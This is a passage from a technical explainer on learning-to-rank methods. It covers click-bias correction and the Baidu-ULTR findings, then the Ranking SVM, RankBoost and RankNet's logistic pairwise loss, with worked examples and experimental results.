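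The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so a test with real people is stronger evidence. Joachims and colleagues trained rankers on 21 days of clicks from the search engine for scientific articles, a small specialist site. They then compared two rankers at a time by merging their results on one page and recording which ranker's results people clicked. The weighted ranker clearly beat both alternatives. It won 95 queries, lost 60 and tied 102 against the same method without weights, and won 87, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned formula.

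The model allows for mistaken clicks if they are equally likely at every rank once the user has looked at a result. Trust bias breaks this condition because it produces extra clicks on poor results near the top. One weight per rank cannot remove these clicks, although the researchers note that a richer model of clicking could account for trust.

### What happened on Baidu's logs

Methods that correct clicks for these biases are known as unbiased learning to rank. Researchers tested them mostly on simulated clicks until the Chinese search company Baidu released Baidu-ULTR, a dataset with over 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and experts' grades for almost 400,000 combinations of query and document. Its creators found that four well-known corrections worked no better overall than raw clicks.

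Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected a fault in the experiment because a random order scored higher than any of the original models. They cleaned the data, removing placeholder entries that made up more than a fifth of the documents, and trained new models. Position bias was strong by all four methods used to estimate it. Correcting for it consistently improved click predictions, but improved the rankings only slightly at best when measured against the experts' grades. The choice of loss mattered far more. Methods based on LambdaRank, which weights each pair by its effect on a measure such as NDCG, did best with or without a correction.

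When they trained language models from scratch on the clicks, some corrections made the rankings worse. Inverse propensity scoring lowered DCG@10, the unnormalized form of NDCG, from 7.25 to 6.30 for models that learned from each result separately, and from 8.48 to 7.45 for models that learned from the whole page. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, beat every model they trained on clicks.

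The researchers consider several explanations. Experts graded documents sampled from the top 1,000 candidates, while users had clicked only among the top ten, so the test included many weak documents unlike any in training. Only 13 percent of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Users may also want something different from what experts reward, in which case a correction could improve results for users without raising benchmark scores. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that the corrections will not improve results on expert grades than that the corrections do not work.

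A search engine that already works well can also make it hard to separate a document's quality from the effect of its position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied two-tower models, which are popular in industry. These models score the document and its position separately, then use a logistic function to turn the sum of the two scores into a click probability. Suppose document A always appears first and gets clicks half the time, which corresponds to a sum of 0, while document B always appears second and gets clicks 27 percent of the time, which corresponds to a sum of −1. The documents could be equally good, with second place lowering the sum by one point. Position could also have no effect and B be worse by one point, or second place could lower the sum by two points and B be better by one. All three explanations fit the clicks perfectly, and no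 amount of data from the same fixed order can distinguish them.

Hager and colleagues prove that the model can separate position from relevance if enough documents appear at more than one rank, or if documents at different ranks have similar features. Such swaps must link all the ranks but need not cover every combination. Even then, a strong production ranker can amplify the model's errors if they correlate with where the ranker places documents. Weighting the training examples to even out each document's exposure across ranks reduces this effect. It is unclear how much of the Baidu result this explains. A lack of swaps is an unlikely cause, according to the 2024 study, because its four estimates of position bias agreed.

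More recent methods report some success on Baidu's data. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) reports better rankings than existing corrections despite Baidu's strong production ranker. In one of its comparisons, however, the new method's settings were chosen using corrected clicks, while the other methods' settings were chosen using raw clicks. *RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether a page received any click and reaches a DCG@10 of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for LambdaRank with no correction and 7.88 for inverse propensity scoring over the whole page. The gain over LambdaRank is real progress on this benchmark, but much smaller than the differences between ordinary losses.

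Other researchers are replacing the assumption that visibility depends only on rank. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) also accounts for differences between queries. One of the methods it uses for comparison is a pairwise method that gives a pair more weight when the user probably saw the unclicked result, so that an unseen document hardly counts as rejected. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) address differences between users, since someone who usually scrolls to the bottom needs a smaller correction than someone who reads two results. The straightforward method would calculate a user-specific propensity each time a result is shown. They propose a different user-aware estimator and show that it has lower variance, so its results depend less on chance. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for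 Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) aims to make ranking scores independent of the sources of bias, and still describes current methods as limited in both theory and practice.

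## Training with the Ranking SVM

The Ranking SVM fits a scoring function to preference pairs by adapting the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes of examples with as wide a gap as possible. It grew out of work by Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer on predicting ordered labels, such as irrelevant, partially relevant and relevant, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*. Ordinary classification ignores the order of the labels, and ordinary regression assumes known distances between them, even though nobody can say whether the step from irrelevant to partially relevant is as large as the next one. Later papers usually cite the same researchers' book chapter, *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (1999).

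### Grades as intervals on a line

Herbrich and his co-authors assumed that every document has a hidden numerical utility and that each grade covers an interval of utilities, with thresholds separating adjacent grades. If the thresholds are −0.5 and 1, a document with a utility of 0.2 is partially relevant. In the simplest case, utility is a weighted sum of features, U(x) = w·x, where x is the feature vector and w is the weight vector.

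The order of two documents doesn't depend on the thresholds. Document a has a higher utility than document b if w·a > w·b, or equivalently w·(a − b) > 0. Ranking therefore becomes the classification of difference vectors a − b, labeled +1 if a has the higher grade and −1 if b does. Every misclassified vector is a pair in the wrong order. Since all pairs share the same w, the result is a scoring function, so its rankings contain no cycles.

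An SVM then looks for weights that separate the utilities of documents with different grades by a wide margin. The closest such documents have neighbouring grades, so these pairs determine the margin. After training, each threshold is set halfway between the utilities of the closest documents on either side of it. If the lowest-scoring relevant document has a utility of 1.4 and the highest-scoring partially relevant one has 0.4, the threshold is 0.9.

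The researchers also gave a theoretical reason to want a wide margin. Suppose a utility function orders all t training pairs correctly, with a gap of at least γ in each. With probability 1 − δ, its chance of inverting a new random pair is then at most

(2/t) × [k log2(8et/k) log2(32t) + log2(8t/δ)].

Here k measures how flexible the utility functions are. It is roughly the largest number of objects they can arrange in any order while keeping a gap of γ/8. Wider gaps allow fewer arrangements, so k falls and the bound tightens. The formula does not include the number of features, which is an advantage for text, where every word can be a feature.

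The bound is loose. With k = 10 and 95 percent confidence, 1,000 pairs give a bound of about 3.4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.08 takes 100,000 pairs. The formula also assumes no training errors, which is rarely realistic with noisy judgments, and it counts each pair as separate evidence, although just 447 documents can form almost 100,000 overlapping pairs. *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability* instead bases its bounds on stability, meaning that changing one training example changes the learned function only slightly. These bounds cover kernel-based ranking methods that penalize large weights, as SVMs do.

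### The first experiments

Herbrich and his co-authors first tested the method on artificial data. They scattered 1,000 points over a square and gave each point one of five grades. Utility was highest near two opposite corners and lowest near the other two, with some random noise. They trained on between 5 and 45 points, using 100 random samples of each size, and measured pairwise error on the rest.

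The new method learned much faster than an SVM that treated the grades as unrelated classes. That SVM had to learn ten separate boundaries, one for every pair of grades, while the new method derived its boundaries from a single utility function. Support vector regression, which predicts a number, did almost as well as the new method. The researchers attribute this to a match between its preset tolerance for error and the spacing of the thresholds. The data also suited the new method, because the grades were generated by a utility function that the model could represent exactly.

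The other test used OHSUMED, a collection of 348,566 medical references with 106 queries and three grades of relevance. The researchers used only one query, about the effects on lipids of combining progesterone with estrogen replacement therapy. They trained on 6 to 24 of its 107 graded documents and ranked the rest. The method again did better than the SVM that ignored the order of the grades, but results from one query are weak evidence that it would work well in a search engine.

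### One pair in Joachims's optimization problem

Joachims turned this approach into a training method for search engines. Since minimizing the number of misordered pairs is NP-hard, he let each pair fall short of its target by an amount called slack, written ξ, and penalized the total:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξ)

subject to w·a ≥ w·b + 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every pair in which a should rank above b.

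The constraint requires a score difference of at least 1. If any positive difference were enough, the optimiser could shrink the weights towards zero without changing the order of any pair. With the target fixed at 1, smaller weights correspond to a wider margin, so minimising ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, favours wide margins. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalised.

With weights w = (1, 0.5), a preferred item with features (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95, and another item with features (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. The score difference d is 0.15, so the order is right, but d falls short of the target of 1 by 0.85, which is the pair's slack.

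For any weights, the smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is max(0, 1 − d), known as the hinge loss. It is zero when d is at least 1 and increases linearly as d falls below 1. A pair in the wrong order has a slack of more than 1, so minimizing the total slack minimizes an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs.

Suppose this were the only pair and C were 1. The weights (1, 0.5) would give an objective value of ½(1 + 0.25) + 0.85 = 1.475. The best weights are (0.3, −0.3), which equal the difference between the two items' features. They give a score difference of 0.18 and an objective value of 0.09 + 0.82 = 0.91. The second weight is negative because the preferred item has less of that feature. If C were 10, the heavier penalty on slack would justify larger weights of about (1.67, −1.67), which give a score difference of 1 and no slack.

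With many pairs, the best w is still a sum of difference vectors, each multiplied by a number between 0 and C. Pairs with a score difference above 1 get zero, so removing them would not change the solution. Pairs with a difference below 1 get C.

### Kernels

A weighted sum cannot represent every useful ranking. In the artificial data above, the best points lie in opposite corners of the square, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates ranks both corners above the centre. Adding the product of the coordinates as a feature would help, but listing every product is impractical when there are thousands of features.

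Kernels let the Ranking SVM use additional features without computing them separately. Because w is a sum of difference vectors, the score of a new document x depends on the training documents only through inner products such as a·x and b·x, and training also needs only inner products. Replacing each inner product with a kernel function K(a, x) has the same effect as computing it on a longer list of features. The kernel (a·x + 1)², which Herbrich and his co-authors used, adds the squares and pairwise products of the original features.

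Using a kernel makes scoring slower because the program has to evaluate the kernel between each new document and many training documents. A linear Ranking SVM needs only one weighted sum per document. Joachims did not use a kernel in his experiments.

### Comparing only within a query

Herbrich and his co-authors treated ranking as ordinal regression, which puts all objects on one scale, whereas Joachims compared documents only within a query. An excellent page for an obscure query may share two words with it, while a poor page for a common query may share ten. Pairing these pages across queries would train the scoring function to favor fewer matching words. Under within-query comparison, two documents with identical feature vectors can rank very differently for different queries, depending on the other documents available.

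Pairing only documents for the same query also reduces the number of training pairs. A hundred queries with ten documents each give at most 4,500 pairs, compared with 499,500 if any two documents can form a pair. A feature with the same value for every candidate for a query, such as the query's length, cancels out in the difference vector, so it has no effect on a linear model.

The thresholds are no longer needed, because a search engine has to order its results but not grade them. They remain useful for tasks such as predicting a film's star rating. For these tasks, *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Keerthi, 2005) compares each item with the thresholds instead of with other items, so the size of the problem grows linearly with the number of items rather than quadratically.

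### The Striver experiments

Joachims tested the Ranking SVM on Striver, a metasearch engine he built. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot and pooled the top 100 results from each. The scoring function used 38 features based on a page's rank in these engines, three that measured how well the query matched the page's title and address, and about 20,000 that described the address, including its length, domain and country code.

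The offline test used 112 of Joachims's own queries from October 2001, with preference pairs from his clicks. As the number of training queries rose to 80, the error on held-out pairs fell to around 10 percent, well below the error rates of Google and MSNSearch.

That figure probably makes the Ranking SVM look more accurate than it was. Joachims's description suggests that the test pairs included the 50 artificial preferences over random candidates that he had added for each click. Three clicks at ranks 1, 3 and 7 would supply five real preferences and 150 artificial, mostly easier ones. The comparison with Google and MSNSearch is also biased against them, because pairs from clicks always contradict the order on the page, which blended the two engines' rankings.

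The online test is better evidence. From October 31, 2001, about 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. By November 20 they had produced 260 queries with clicks, which Joachims used for training. From then until December 2, he blended the learned ranking with one of three others on each results page and recorded which ranking's results attracted more clicks. One of the three, Toprank, listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

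| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned | Fewer clicks on learned | Tie | No clicks | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95 percent level. The learned ranker had an advantage over Google because its features included Google's ranking as well as those of four other engines. The comparison with Toprank is more informative because Toprank used the same five rankings. Learning how to combine them with the other features evidently helped.

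The learned weights reflect this group's preferences. The largest, 0.60, was for the match between the query and the page's title, followed by 0.48 for appearing in Google's top ten. Pages from CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, got 0.22, and pages with German web addresses got 0.17. These preferences make sense for computer scientists in Dortmund but would worsen the results for someone shopping online.

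The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred queries can adapt a ranking to a small group with similar interests, but not that the same method would beat Google for the general public, whose preferences conflict more. The significance test also treats each query as independent, although a few heavy users could have contributed many of them. Joachims used the result to argue for personalizing search, but left open how large a group should be and how far one person could distort the ranking by repeatedly clicking the same links.

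### Making training faster

Clicks usually produce only a few pairs per query, so the training set grows in proportion to the number of queries. Grades produce many more pairs, and the early software built a difference vector for each one. According to *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* (2010), training time with standard solvers grows with at least the fourth power of the number of examples, so training on twice as many examples would take at least sixteen times as long.

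Joachims (2006), in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, found a way to avoid listing the pairs. At each step, the solver needs the sum of the difference vectors for all pairs that fall short of the margin. Many of these pairs share a document, but the solver needs only two counts for each document: the number of these pairs in which it is preferred, and the number in which the other document is preferred. If a document is preferred in three of these pairs and not preferred in one, its feature vector enters the sum 3 − 1 = 2 times.

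Sorting the documents by score makes the counting quick. If a relevant document scores 2, every less relevant document that scores above 1 falls inside the margin. This cutoff drops as the program moves down the list of relevant documents, so a single pass finds all the counts. For a fixed number of grades, training time grows roughly as n log n. Joachims reported that the method could easily handle hundreds of thousands of examples, while existing solvers struggled with a few thousand. The program has to repeat the pass for each grade, but the 2010 paper avoids this repetition by using a search tree to count.

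Chapelle and Keerthi (2009), in *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, also avoided building the difference vectors. They squared the hinge loss to make it smooth, which let them use Newton's method, an optimization technique that uses the loss's curvature. Squaring the loss barely changed the quality of the rankings, and their solver was about 100,000 times faster than SVMLight, the program researchers had been using.

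This faster training changed how the Ranking SVM compared with other methods. The LETOR benchmark experiments had stopped SVMLight after 5,000 iterations to save time, before it had finished training, and the Ranking SVM appeared to be among the worst methods tested. When Chapelle and Keerthi trained it fully, it achieved the best published result on OHSUMED, which suggests that its earlier low scores were due as much to the early stopping as to the method.

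Sculley used an even simpler method in *Large Scale Learning to Rank*. He drew pairs at random and updated the weights after each one, which cut training time by orders of magnitude with no observable loss in ranking quality. *Large-scale Kernel RankSVM* adapts the tree-based counting to kernels for nonlinear models.

### Giving some pairs more weight

The Ranking SVM's loss counts every pair equally, whichever solver minimizes it. *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2006) multiplies each pair's hinge loss by two weights. One depends on the pair's combination of grades and is meant to penalize mistakes near the top of the list more heavily. The other is inversely proportional to the query's number of pairs, so that queries with many pairs don't dominate training.

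To set the weight for each pair of grades, the researchers started with a perfect ranking for each query, swapped a random document of one grade with a random document of the other, and measured the average drop in NDCG@1, which depends only on the first result. Swaps further down have no effect on it, so pairs of lower grades get little weight, and only from queries with no higher-graded documents.

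On OHSUMED, each weight improved the rankings, and using both worked best. For example, on a query about a type of lymphoma, the ordinary Ranking SVM put a partially relevant document first, followed by two definitely relevant ones. The weighted version put a definitely relevant document first but made mistakes lower down. Both had two pairs in the wrong order among their top five results, but the weighted version raised NDCG@1 from 0.33 to 1.

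The researchers also tested 2,198 queries from a commercial search engine, with six grades and 426 features. The grade weights helped again, but the query weights made little difference. Most of these queries had fewer than 100 pairs, while some OHSUMED queries had more than 10,000, so queries with many pairs were less likely to dominate training. Both weights stay fixed throughout training, so a pair's weight doesn't depend on whether the current model places its documents at the top or bottom of the list.

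## Training with RankBoost

RankBoost also learns from weighted preference pairs, but it changes the weights during training to emphasize the pairs that earlier rounds put in the wrong order. Freund and colleagues presented it at a conference in 1998 and published the full account in 2003. They adapted it from AdaBoost, which builds an accurate classifier from many crude rules that each do slightly better than guessing. RankBoost uses rankings as the crude rules.

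### Incomplete rankings and uneven feedback

RankBoost combines a set of existing rankings, called ranking features. To recommend films to a viewer named Alice, a program can treat every other viewer's ratings as a ranking feature, because they place some films above others. A ranking feature may leave some films unranked, since most viewers have seen only a fraction of them, but the final scoring function must score every film.

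RankBoost uses only the order within each ranking feature, not the underlying ratings or scores. It can therefore combine rankings from search engines whose internal scores have different meanings or are secret.

The feedback is a number for each pair of items. Its sign shows which item should rank higher, and its size, or weight, shows how much the pair matters. Zero means no preference, which suits pairs there is no reason to compare. The feedback need not be transitive. If it contains cycles, training tries to minimize the total weight of pairs in the wrong order. The program first rescales the weights to add up to 1. Below, D(a, b) is the starting weight of a pair in which a should rank above b.

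### What happens in a round

Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a weak ranking h, which consists of one ranking feature and a threshold. Items above the threshold get h = 1 and the rest get h = 0. Items on which the feature abstains all get the same default value, 0 or 1.
2. Add up the weight R of the pairs that h orders correctly and the weight W of the pairs it reverses, and set α = ½ ln(R/W).
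3. Multiply the weight of each pair by exp(−α(h(a) − h(b))). If α is positive, this lowers the weight of correct pairs, raises that of reversed pairs and leaves ties alone.
4. Divide every weight by the new total, Z, so that the weights add up to 1 again.

After T rounds, the score of an item x is

H(x) = α1 h1(x) + α2 h2(x) + ... + αT hT(x).

Suppose Alice prefers film A to B, C to D, and E to F, and each pair has a weight of 1/3. The first weak ranking orders two pairs correctly and reverses E and F. Then α = ½ ln 2 = 0.347. The weights of the two correct pairs fall to 0.236 each and the weight of the reversed pair rises to 0.471, for a total of Z = 0.943. Dividing by Z gives new weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The first weak ranking now orders only half the weight correctly, which is no better than guessing, so the program has to choose a different one. The table continues the example for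 two more rounds, each with a weak ranking that makes one mistake.

| Round | Weight of A over B | Weight of C over D | Weight of E over F | Pair reversed | α | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | E over F | 0.347 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | C over D | 0.549 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 | A over B | 0.805 | 0.745 |

The final score differences are 0.09, 0.60 and 1.01. All three are positive, so the combined ranking orders every pair correctly, even though each weak ranking got one wrong.

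The best weak ranking has the smallest Z, but Freund and colleagues looked for the one with the largest gap between R and W, which is faster to compute. For each item, the program adds the weights of the pairs in which it is preferred and subtracts the weights of those in which the other item is preferred. It then sums these totals down a ranking feature's list, and the running sum at each point is the gap for a threshold placed there. A single correction accounts for items on which the feature abstains.

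If W exceeds R, α is negative and the weak ranking counts in reverse, which does not always help. In a test on web searches, Freund and colleagues compared ordinary RankBoost with a version that keeps the total weight of each weak ranking positive, so that an item never loses points for being higher on a list. The restricted version had higher training error but lower error on new queries, and they used it in their main experiments.

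### Why the training error falls

A short proof links the Z values to the ranking loss, the weighted form of pairwise error. Let d = H(a) − H(b). Each round multiplies a pair's weight by exp(−α(h(a) − h(b))) and divides it by Z, so after T rounds the weight is

D(a, b) × exp(−d) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT).

These weights add up to 1, which means that

Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT = sum over all pairs of D(a, b) × exp(−d).

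If a pair is in the wrong order, d is zero or negative, so exp(−d) is at least 1. Each correctly ordered pair adds a positive amount. The sum is therefore at least as large as the ranking loss, and so is the product of the Z values.

In the example, the product is 0.943 after one round, when the actual loss is 0.333, and 0.609 after three rounds, when the loss is zero. The bound is loose, but it falls quickly if each weak ranking is a little better than guessing. If R exceeds W by at least r in every round, each Z is at most √(1 − r²). With r = 0.2, the bound is at most 0.13 after a hundred rounds.

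The proof also shows that RankBoost's surrogate loss is the exponential loss, exp(−d). It rises much more steeply than the hinge loss for pairs in the wrong order, reaching about 20 at d = −3, so a few mislabelled pairs can get much of the weight.

### When items are only relevant or irrelevant

Storing a weight for every pair takes a lot of memory when there are many items. With 100 relevant documents and 10,000 irrelevant ones, there are a million pairs. But if every relevant document should rank above every irrelevant one, the weight of a pair can be the product of two weights, one for each document. The update also splits into two factors, exp(−αh(a)) for the relevant document and exp(αh(b)) for the irrelevant one. RankBoost then needs only 10,100 weights, and its memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of documents. With several queries, the same method works within each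 one.

A model with low training error can still rank new items poorly. The usual bounds for classifiers assume independent training examples, but pairs that share an item are not independent. Freund and colleagues assume that the relevant items are drawn independently from one distribution and the irrelevant items from another. They apply a classification bound twice, once to each group. The resulting bound depends on the number of items in each group, not on the much larger number of pairs.

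The assumption holds only approximately, since people choose films partly based on films they have already seen. The bound is also too loose to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. For 50 rounds with the simplest weak rankings it covers and 10,000 items of each kind, the bound on the gap between training and test error is still more than 3, although neither error can exceed 1.

The bound also gets worse with every round. *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost* (Rudin and Schapire, 2009) proves a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds and covers general preference pairs. It depends on the margin, the smallest score difference among the training pairs after rescaling the α values to add up to 1. A wider margin gives a better guarantee, as it does for the Ranking SVM. But RankBoost doesn't always find the widest margin. In one constructed case, it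 settles at a margin of 1/3 when 3/8 is possible. Rudin and Schapire describe a modified version that reaches the maximum under certain conditions.

### Finding home pages

Freund and colleagues first tested RankBoost on metasearch, using data that Cohen, Schapire and Singer had collected. The task was to find the home pages of machine-learning researchers and of universities. The ranking features were search templates, which turned a name into a query for the AltaVista search engine. One template, for example, added the words "machine" and "learning" to a researcher's name. There were 16 templates for researchers and 22 for universities, and each query returned up to 30 pages. The feedback placed the correct home page above every other page for the same name.

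The data covered 210 researchers and 290 universities for which at least one template had found the correct page. RankBoost trained on three-quarters of the queries at a time and ranked the rest. The table shows how often the correct page came first, in the top 10 and in the top 30.

| Method | First | Top 10 | Top 30 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: RankBoost | 102 | 184 | 202 | 4.38 |
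| Researchers: best template for first place | 117 | 167 | 181 | 6.80 |
| Researchers: best template for the top 10 | 112 | 179 | 187 | 5.33 |
| Universities: RankBoost | 95 | 215 | 263 | 7.74 |
| Universities: best template | 112 | 221 | 247 | 8.17 |

The comparison favours the templates in one respect, because the researchers picked the best ones by their results on the test data, whereas RankBoost was trained without that data. But RankBoost had an advantage in the top 30 because it could draw on pages from every template.

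RankBoost put the right page first less often than the best template in both tasks. The pairwise loss helps explain this, since it counts every page above the correct one equally. Moving the correct page from rank 30 to rank 20 fixes ten pairs, while moving it from second to first fixes only one. RankBoost was in effect trained to reduce the average rank, and it did better than the best template on that measure in both tasks. Someone looking for a home page would probably care more about the first result. For universities, one template was the best at every cut-off, and Freund and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who had found it would not need RankBoost.

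### Recommending films

The second experiment used ratings from EachMovie, a recommendation service that Digital Equipment Corporation ran for 18 months from March 1996. The data contain 2,811,983 ratings of 1,628 films by 61,625 viewers. Freund and colleagues used the ratings of 100 to 2,000 viewers as ranking features and trained a separate scoring function for each target viewer. They trained on pairs drawn from half of the films the target had rated and tested on the other half.

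The experiments compared RankBoost with three other methods. Regression predicted the target viewer's ratings as a weighted sum of other viewers' ratings. The nearest-neighbour method found the viewer whose ranking was closest to the target viewer's and copied that viewer's preferences. Vector similarity averaged the ratings of all the other viewers, giving more weight to those with similar tastes and correcting for how high each viewer's ratings usually were.

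RankBoost clearly beat regression and nearest neighbour on pairwise error and on three measures of how high each method ranked the target viewer's favourite films. But both baselines were weak. Regression's pairwise error was only slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The nearest neighbour had usually not seen all the test films, and the default score for unseen films sometimes put them at the top of the list, so the first favourite appeared lower than it would have in a random order.

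Vector similarity came much closer to RankBoost, performing almost as well with 100 or 200 viewers as features and falling behind only with more. It had the lowest pairwise error of all the methods when the target viewer had rated no more than 40 films, at most 20 of which were available for training. With more than 100 rated films, its results became mediocre, while RankBoost's pairwise error continued to fall. RankBoost therefore needed a good deal of feedback from each person before its extra flexibility became an advantage, and a new user of a recommendation service has usually given very little. Freund and colleagues suggest including vector similarity among the weak rankings, so that RankBoost could rely on it when data are scarce.

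Freund et al. took the results as evidence that relative preferences are more informative than absolute scores. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because RankBoost differs from regression in other ways, and regression may have overfitted. They proposed rescaling each viewer's ratings to the same mean and spread before running the regression, but did not report doing so.

### Why AdaBoost ranks well too

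Several researchers noticed that AdaBoost, which learns only to separate relevant from irrelevant items, also ranks them well when they are sorted by its scores. Rudin and Schapire found a reason by comparing the loss functions of AdaBoost and RankBoost. AdaBoost minimizes P + N, where P is the sum of exp(−H(x)) over the relevant items, N is the sum of exp(H(x)) over the irrelevant ones, and H(x) is the score of item x. RankBoost's loss is a sum over every pair of a relevant and an irrelevant item, which factors into P × N.

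Adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking, but it changes the ratio of P to N. Suppose P = 4 and N = 1, so their sum is 5 and their product is 4. Adding ln 2 to every score halves P and doubles N. The sum falls to 4, the smallest value possible with a product of 4. If AdaBoost can add such a constant, its sum becomes twice the square root of the product, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

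Rudin and Schapire prove that AdaBoost and RankBoost approach the same pairwise error on the training data if AdaBoost's crude rules include one that gives every item the same answer and no relevant item ends up tied with an irrelevant one. Adding the right constant to RankBoost's scores also makes it as good a classifier as AdaBoost on that data.

These results apply only after unlimited rounds, and they don't guarantee equal performance on new data. In Rudin and Schapire's experience, AdaBoost reaches a good classification sooner, while RankBoost reaches a good ranking sooner, so the choice still matters if training stops early. The argument also requires every relevant item to be paired with every irrelevant one. In web search, where pairs come only from within a query, each query would need its own constant.

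### Choosing between sentences

Pairwise losses were used in language processing as early as 2000, when Michael Collins used a boosting method based on RankBoost to improve a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Collins and Koo describe the method in full in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. The parser proposed an average of 27 structures per sentence and gave each a probability. A second model then reordered them using that probability and more than 500,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the structure contains a particular grammatical rule.

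Collins trained on 36,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with about a million candidate structures. For each sentence, he paired the candidate closest to a hand-made analysis with every other candidate and minimized the exponential loss. He weighted each pair according to how much better the first candidate was, which worked slightly better than equal weights.

With so many features, some appear only in the better candidates, so for them W is zero and α is infinite. Collins and Koo prevent this by adding a small amount to both R and W. They also speed up training by recalculating only the features that occur in the same candidates as the one just chosen. A hundred thousand rounds then take about as much work as 37 passes through the data, roughly 2,700 times less than recalculating every feature each round.

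The reranker raised the parser's F-measure from 88.2 to 89.75 percent, reducing the error by about 13 percent. F-measure combines the share of correct phrases the parser finds with the share of its proposed phrases that are correct.

Collins formed preference pairs by comparing each candidate with a reference answer, whereas *SPoT*, by Walker, Rambow and Rogati, used human ratings. Their program was part of a telephone travel-booking system that had to confirm details such as the departure city and date while asking the next question. For each of 100 such turns, a simple generator produced up to 20 ways of combining the information into sentences, 1,868 in all. Two experts rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average ratings to form preference pairs among the candidates for each turn.

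RankBoost trained on these pairs with 3,291 features. Some of the learned rules are easy to read, such as one that lowered a candidate's score by 0.85 if its underlying structure had two or more pronouns, and another that lowered it by a further 0.34 if there was a third. On turns left out of training, RankBoost's choices had an average rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the experts' favourites and 2.76 for a random choice.

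In a separate test, 60 people rated the output of several systems. Walker and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ratings for RankBoost's choices and those for an existing system whose templates developers had refined by hand over a long period. The ratings used to train RankBoost took about three person-days to collect.

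## Training with RankNet's logistic loss

RankBoost and the Ranking SVM treat the preferred order of each pair as certain. RankNet, which Burges and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives that order a target probability. If eight out of ten judges prefer document a to document b, the target can be 0.8, and training adjusts the scores so that their difference predicts 0.8. In most of their experiments, the researchers set the target to 1, which gives the logistic pairwise loss.

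### From a target probability to a loss

Let d be a's score minus b's score, and let t be the target probability that a ranks above b. RankNet turns the score difference into a prediction with the logistic function,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

and measures the mismatch between P and t with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities:

C = −t ln P − (1 − t) ln(1 − P).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

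C = ln(1 + exp(d)) − t × d.

When t = 1, the loss ln(1 + exp(d)) − t × d equals ln(1 + exp(−d)), the logistic pairwise loss. With respect to d, the slope of ln(1 + exp(d)) is P and the slope of t × d is t, so the gradient of the loss is P − t, the predicted probability minus the target.

Suppose the score difference d is 1 and the target t is 1. The prediction is 0.731, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. The gradient is negative, so a larger score difference would lower the loss, and training moves the two scores further apart. If the target were 0.6, the gradient would be +0.131 and training would bring them closer together.

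With a target of 1, the gradient shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero, whereas the hinge loss has zero gradient once a pair's score difference reaches 1. Two documents with equal scores have a logistic loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and a gradient of −0.5, so training separates them.

### One network and two documents

RankNet's scoring function is a neural network. To train on a pair, the program runs the network on document a, stores the intermediate values, and then runs it on document b with the same weights. This is equivalent to having two identical copies of the network side by side. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how each weight affects a network's output, then gives two slopes for every weight, one for each document's score. The gradient of the loss for that weight is

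(P − t) × (slope of a's score − slope of b's score).

The program changes the weight by a small multiple of this amount in the opposite direction.

The pair from the Ranking SVM example shows what one training step does to the simplest network, a weighted sum of the features. The preferred document has features (0.8, 0.3), the other has (0.5, 0.6), and the weights are (1, 0.5), so d = 0.15 and P = 0.537. The slope of a score with respect to a weight is the matching feature, so the gradient is −0.463 × (0.3, −0.3) = (−0.139, 0.139). Subtracting the full gradient, a much larger step than RankNet would take, changes the weights to (1.139, 0.361) and raises d to 0.23.

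The example also shows that two documents with nearly identical features produce only a small update, even if the model ranks them in the wrong order. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language-model reward models, which use this loss. Giving more weight to pairs of similar responses improved their reward models, especially on reasoning problems, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by a single step.

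### Adding up the gradients for each document

The first version of RankNet updated the weights after every pair, which required two forward and two backward passes through the network. A document that appeared in twenty pairs went through the network twenty times. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) introduced a method that removed this repetition. It scores each document for a query once, adds up the gradients from all the pairs the document belongs to, and runs a single backward pass with the total.

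Suppose documents A, B and C should rank in that order but have scores of 1, 2 and 0. Each pair pushes the preferred document's score up by 1 − P and the other document's score down by the same amount, where P is the model's predicted probability that the preferred document ranks higher.

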